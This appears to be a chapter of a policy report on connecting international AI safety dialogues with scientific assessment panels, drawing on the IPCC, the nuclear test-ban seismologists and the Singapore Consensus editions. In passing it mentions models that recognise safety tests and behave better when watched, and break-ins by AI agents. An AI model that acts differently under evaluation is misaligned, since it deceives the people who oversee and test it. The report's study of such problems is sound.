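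Later in 1988 the two UN bodies set up the IPCC, with governments as its members, so the subject was no longer left to this small group. American officials had pushed for this, some because they distrusted scientists who answered to no government. Agencies in Washington also disagreed about whether to start work on a treaty, and both sides could accept an official review. *Origin and Design*, a study of the decision, points out that the decision gave policymakers a direct way to influence the panel's work. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describes the IPCC as keeping a difficult balance between being "scientifically sound and politically correct".

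Bolin became the IPCC's first chair and brought his experience of Villach to the new body. The Advisory Group became inactive within a few years.

The scientists had helped to win governments' attention, but they were also lucky with their timing, because the United States had a very hot summer in 1988 and governments had just agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer. The scientists then lost control of the subject. Franz found that the debate over how to respond to climate change soon bore little resemblance to the conclusions at Villach.

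Organisers of AI dialogues can learn from the order of events. The participants at Villach already had a long scientific study when they drew their conclusions, so a sceptic could check the evidence separately from the advice. The later workshops on targets moved closer to decisions that governments regard as their own, which probably gave governments another reason to want a panel they controlled.

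### Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

The 1963 test ban left underground nuclear tests legal, partly because governments disagreed about how well seismometers could distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. Experts had been discussing how large a seismic network was needed since 1958. At a conference in Geneva that July, the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 land-based posts, each with about ten seismometers, according to Console in *The GSE Story*. By 1969 a study for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, suggested that 50 to 100 high-quality stations could monitor underground explosions effectively.

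In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for an ad hoc working group, the Group of Scientific Experts. The group worked under renewed mandates until 1996. Governments appointed its members, most of them seismologists, so Americans and Soviets served in the same official body. Their task was to work out how countries could exchange and analyse seismic data. Their mandate did not allow them to judge whether the resulting network would be good enough to verify a treaty. This limit made it easier for them to cooperate while their governments disagreed about whether to have a treaty.

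The group met about twice a year. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) describes its thirty-second session, which lasted two weeks. Between sessions, national institutes did most of the work and paid for it. The group also organised three large technical tests:

- In 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the time at which a signal reached a station.
- In 1991 they exchanged complete recordings of ground movement as well, and data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed them.
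- In 1995 they started a trial of a nearly complete global system, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty.

The step from sharing measurements to sharing recordings mattered because a country that reports only its own measurements can misread a suspicious signal or leave it out. Other countries can check a complete recording themselves. In August 1986 the Soviet Union formally proposed exchanging such recordings, so by then the idea had support on both sides of the Cold War.

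The group could not make governments want a ban, and treaty negotiations began only in 1994, 18 years after the group started work. But by then its members had designed and tested much of the seismic network, and the negotiators used that network as a model for the treaty's three other monitoring systems. Governments opened the treaty for signature in 1996. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* (2009) describes the political obstacles that then kept it from entering into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it. The monitoring network operates anyway, and detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.

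Governments could use the same method to prepare for AI incidents. Technical experts from several countries could each classify the same ten invented incidents and compare their answers. They could then practise sending a short alert, followed by computer logs if another country asked for them. The exercise would reveal disagreements about which incidents deserve an alert. By mid-November 2026, the US and Chinese governments had not publicly said which incidents would deserve one through their own channel.

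These drills would be less useful for catching a country that cheats. A seismometer in Norway could detect a Soviet explosion, but a foreign government usually cannot detect an AI incident inside a company's computers.

### The first Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is the closest existing hybrid of a dialogue and an assessment for AI. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. A planning committee of eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, had prepared a draft that drew on the Safety Report and on research agendas from other groups, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British AI institute (Song, Xue and colleagues, *Singapore Consensus*, 2025). Participants commented on the draft in writing and in person, and the organisers revised it several times.

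An assessment therefore supplied much of the starting material, and the meeting turned it into an agenda. The agenda divides technical research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It leaves out AI policy research.

Song and colleagues also identified "areas of mutual interest", where rivals would gain from sharing results. They compared this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because any crash damages confidence in flying. Examples in AI include ways of checking claims about a system and thresholds for when a risk is too high.

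### What changed in 2026

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which had helped organise the first meeting, convened another in May 2026. Two months later, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They again worked from a draft that drew on the Safety Report, and revised the draft after participants commented.

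| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Planning or steering committee | 8 people | 14 people, including all 8 from 2025 |
| Research areas | Risk assessment, development and control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| American developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | The same, except xAI |
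| Large Chinese technology companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei |
| Public bodies outside Singapore, among others | AI safety institutes from Britain, Japan and South Korea, and the EU's AI Office | The same, plus India's IT ministry and CAICT, the Chinese think tank |

The company and government rows list the employers of people named as contributors. Those people took part as individuals, so their employers are not committed to the text. Neither edition names anyone from a US federal agency. Staff from Chinese universities and research institutes took part in both years. Staff from large Chinese companies joined in 2026, which is important because those companies' engineers know how Chinese firms build and test systems.

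Bengio and colleagues added societal resilience (preparation for failures and misuse) because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also gave more attention to models that recognise safety tests and to open-weight models, which they estimated were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

Two other additions made the document more useful to officials. A short guide sorts the research priorities into seven policy areas, such as child safety and biological security. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. For each principle, the writers compared company practice with official guidance from places such as China, the EU, Singapore and the United States. They treated independent adoption of the same practice as a sign of convergence, but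 called their findings exploratory because the field was young.

### Why research priorities were easier to agree on than risk levels

A list of research priorities can include almost every expert's preferred subject. An expert who expects AI to cause a catastrophe and one who thinks this very unlikely can both support better tests for dangerous capabilities. But they would struggle to agree on a single probability of catastrophe, because at least one of them would have to give way.

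Agreeing on risk levels also affects particular companies and countries. If a Chinese and an American scientist agreed that a certain kind of model was too dangerous to release, they would imply that developers at home should stop releasing it. They could agree that researchers should study such models without asking anyone to stop. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues argued that agreeing on an agenda and sharing much of the research served every party at "little to no competitive cost".

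This makes the agreement less impressive than the word "consensus" suggests. Ranking the priorities is harder, since money spent on one project is not available for another. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that not all the contributors agreed on how to rank them. They also noted that the contributors came from only some parts of the world and had worked in English.

The choice of participants may also have made agreement easier. At least seven people named in the 2026 edition worked for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Of these, one was on the steering committee, one helped coordinate the writing and one worked in the secretariat. Their presence does not make the research agenda wrong, and many contributors came from companies that oppose a pause. But a government that wanted to know how dangerous AI is would need to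 hear from a more balanced group.

A better test of the Consensus will be whether anyone pays for the research. Singapore's digital minister mentioned offers of funding for the projects the Consensus prioritised, but did not name the donors or the amounts (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

### From Singapore to the UN

At the May meeting, Teo also thanked the UN Development Programme for working with IMDA and a local AI safety group to connect the discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue. In Geneva that July, she told other governments about the Consensus, according to a transcript of her remarks. Having a minister report the results of a scientists' meeting to other governments is a simple and effective link, but those governments then hear about the science from a country with its own policies to promote.

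Singapore had several such policies by the autumn. In September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). In October its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). Shared incident reporting is one of the priorities in the 2026 Consensus, so the scientists may have influenced Wong's proposal, but it could also have had other sources. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, had already called for coordinated incident reporting at the Delhi summit in February, and the summer's break-ins by AI agents had made the need for it obvious.

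### An illustrative year

The calendar below is for a hypothetical panel that reports each July, as the UN Panel did in 2026. A panel that reported in May would start two months earlier.

| Month | What happens | What leaves the room or becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| September | The panel invites questions from anyone | Its provisional topics and the questions it receives |
| November | 24 people hold a two-day closed workshop | An unsigned list of up to ten questions and disagreements |
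| December to February | Two researchers who missed the workshop check each item against published evidence | A log of what they found |
| March | The panel writes a draft and outside experts review it | The reviewers' comments, without names if they prefer |
| April | Authors and critics hold a one-day closed session on disputed passages | Suggested wording, with reasons |
| May | The panel settles the text | Nothing yet |
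| June | Governments receive an advance copy and may report factual errors | Any corrections, listed in the report |
| July | The panel publishes and presents its report | The findings, with any dissent printed beside them |
| October | Experts and officials discuss the consequences in private | A short note with questions for the next report |

For the November workshop, the organisers could invite eight panel members, eight regular participants in dialogues such as IDAIS, and eight people who belong to neither group. The last eight should include sceptics and people from countries without large AI companies. Participants should take away questions rather than quotations, because a question is less likely to identify the person who raised it.

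Suppose someone at the workshop says that a company's newest model behaves better when it suspects a test, and that this happened in 40 percent of the company's trials. The list would include only the question of how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. The researchers checking it would find that Bengio and colleagues discuss this problem in both the 2026 Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. They would follow the references to the original studies, look for studies that found the opposite, and record both.

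The panel could include a finding based on the studies if they were good, or describe the dispute if they conflicted. It would leave out the 40 percent figure unless the company published it, though it could list the missing data as a gap and ask developers to provide it.

Dissent should appear next to the finding it concerns, with the number of members who share it and their names only if they agree.

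The panel would also have to keep its evidence up to date. At the rates the UN Panel cited, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would grow roughly two- to fourfold between a workshop in November and a report in July. The panel should therefore accept newly published evidence until it settles the text in May. Holding the meeting in October gives officials time to read the report. The programme of the 2026 Global Dialogue allowed one hour for presenting the UN Panel's report before ministers began their speeches, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

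A panel with too little money or time for all this could drop the April session first, since reviewers can send their objections in writing.

### The same few people in every forum

All four scientists who convened the first IDAIS meeting sat on the 2026 Singapore steering committee. Bengio, Yao and Zhang also have roles in the Safety Report, and Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel. Kwan Yee Ng, one of the Safety Report's writers, helped coordinate the writing of the 2026 Consensus.

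If these people share a blind spot, four respected bodies may share it too. Overlapping roles can also help, as when the IPCC gained in Bolin a chair who already knew the science and the scientists. Few Chinese experts know the field well, have good connections at home and can travel freely, so a strict ban on holding several roles could keep the best participants out of a dialogue.

Organisers could limit the problem without a ban. Someone who leads a panel should not choose the guests for its workshop, and the researchers who check the evidence should have no role in the dialogue. Each body could also reserve a third of its places for people who have never taken part in any of the other bodies, as the November workshop does.

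### Claims nobody can trace

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has hundreds of references but puts none beside some of its boldest statements. One is that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". Another is that scientists broadly expect AI's most advanced hacking abilities to spread and cause disruption within months. Both may be correct, and the contributors included people well placed to judge, but a reader cannot tell whether the statements rest on published studies, private information or informal conversation.

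Errors can spread in the same way. Song and colleagues wrote that 33 governments backed the Safety Report, although the nominations came from 30 countries and three international organisations. Circular evidence is a more serious problem. The Singapore drafts drew on the Safety Report, so if the UN Panel cited both as separate support for a finding, it might be counting the same study twice.

The log of evidence would prevent most of these problems, because the panel would cite the original study rather than the document that repeated it. A participant could still publish a thin blog post just to make a private claim citable, so the researchers would have to judge the quality of each source they find. They should not know who raised the question.

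### If a closed remark leaks

There seems to be no public record of a damaging leak from an AI dialogue, but organisers should plan for one. If a newspaper reported that a Chinese scientist at the November workshop had called a Beijing laboratory careless, the scientist could face punishment at home, and colleagues would probably stay away the next year. American critics might also say that secret meetings had shaped the panel's report.

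The panel could use the log to show its critics that every finding rested on public evidence. Publishing the list of questions soon after the workshop would also leave less for a journalist to uncover, but neither step would help the scientist.

Because the participants bear most of the risk, they should decide whether to connect their dialogue to an assessment. Some groups may prefer to send the panel a public statement and keep their conversations separate. The panel would lose some early warnings, but the scientists would still have a place to talk.
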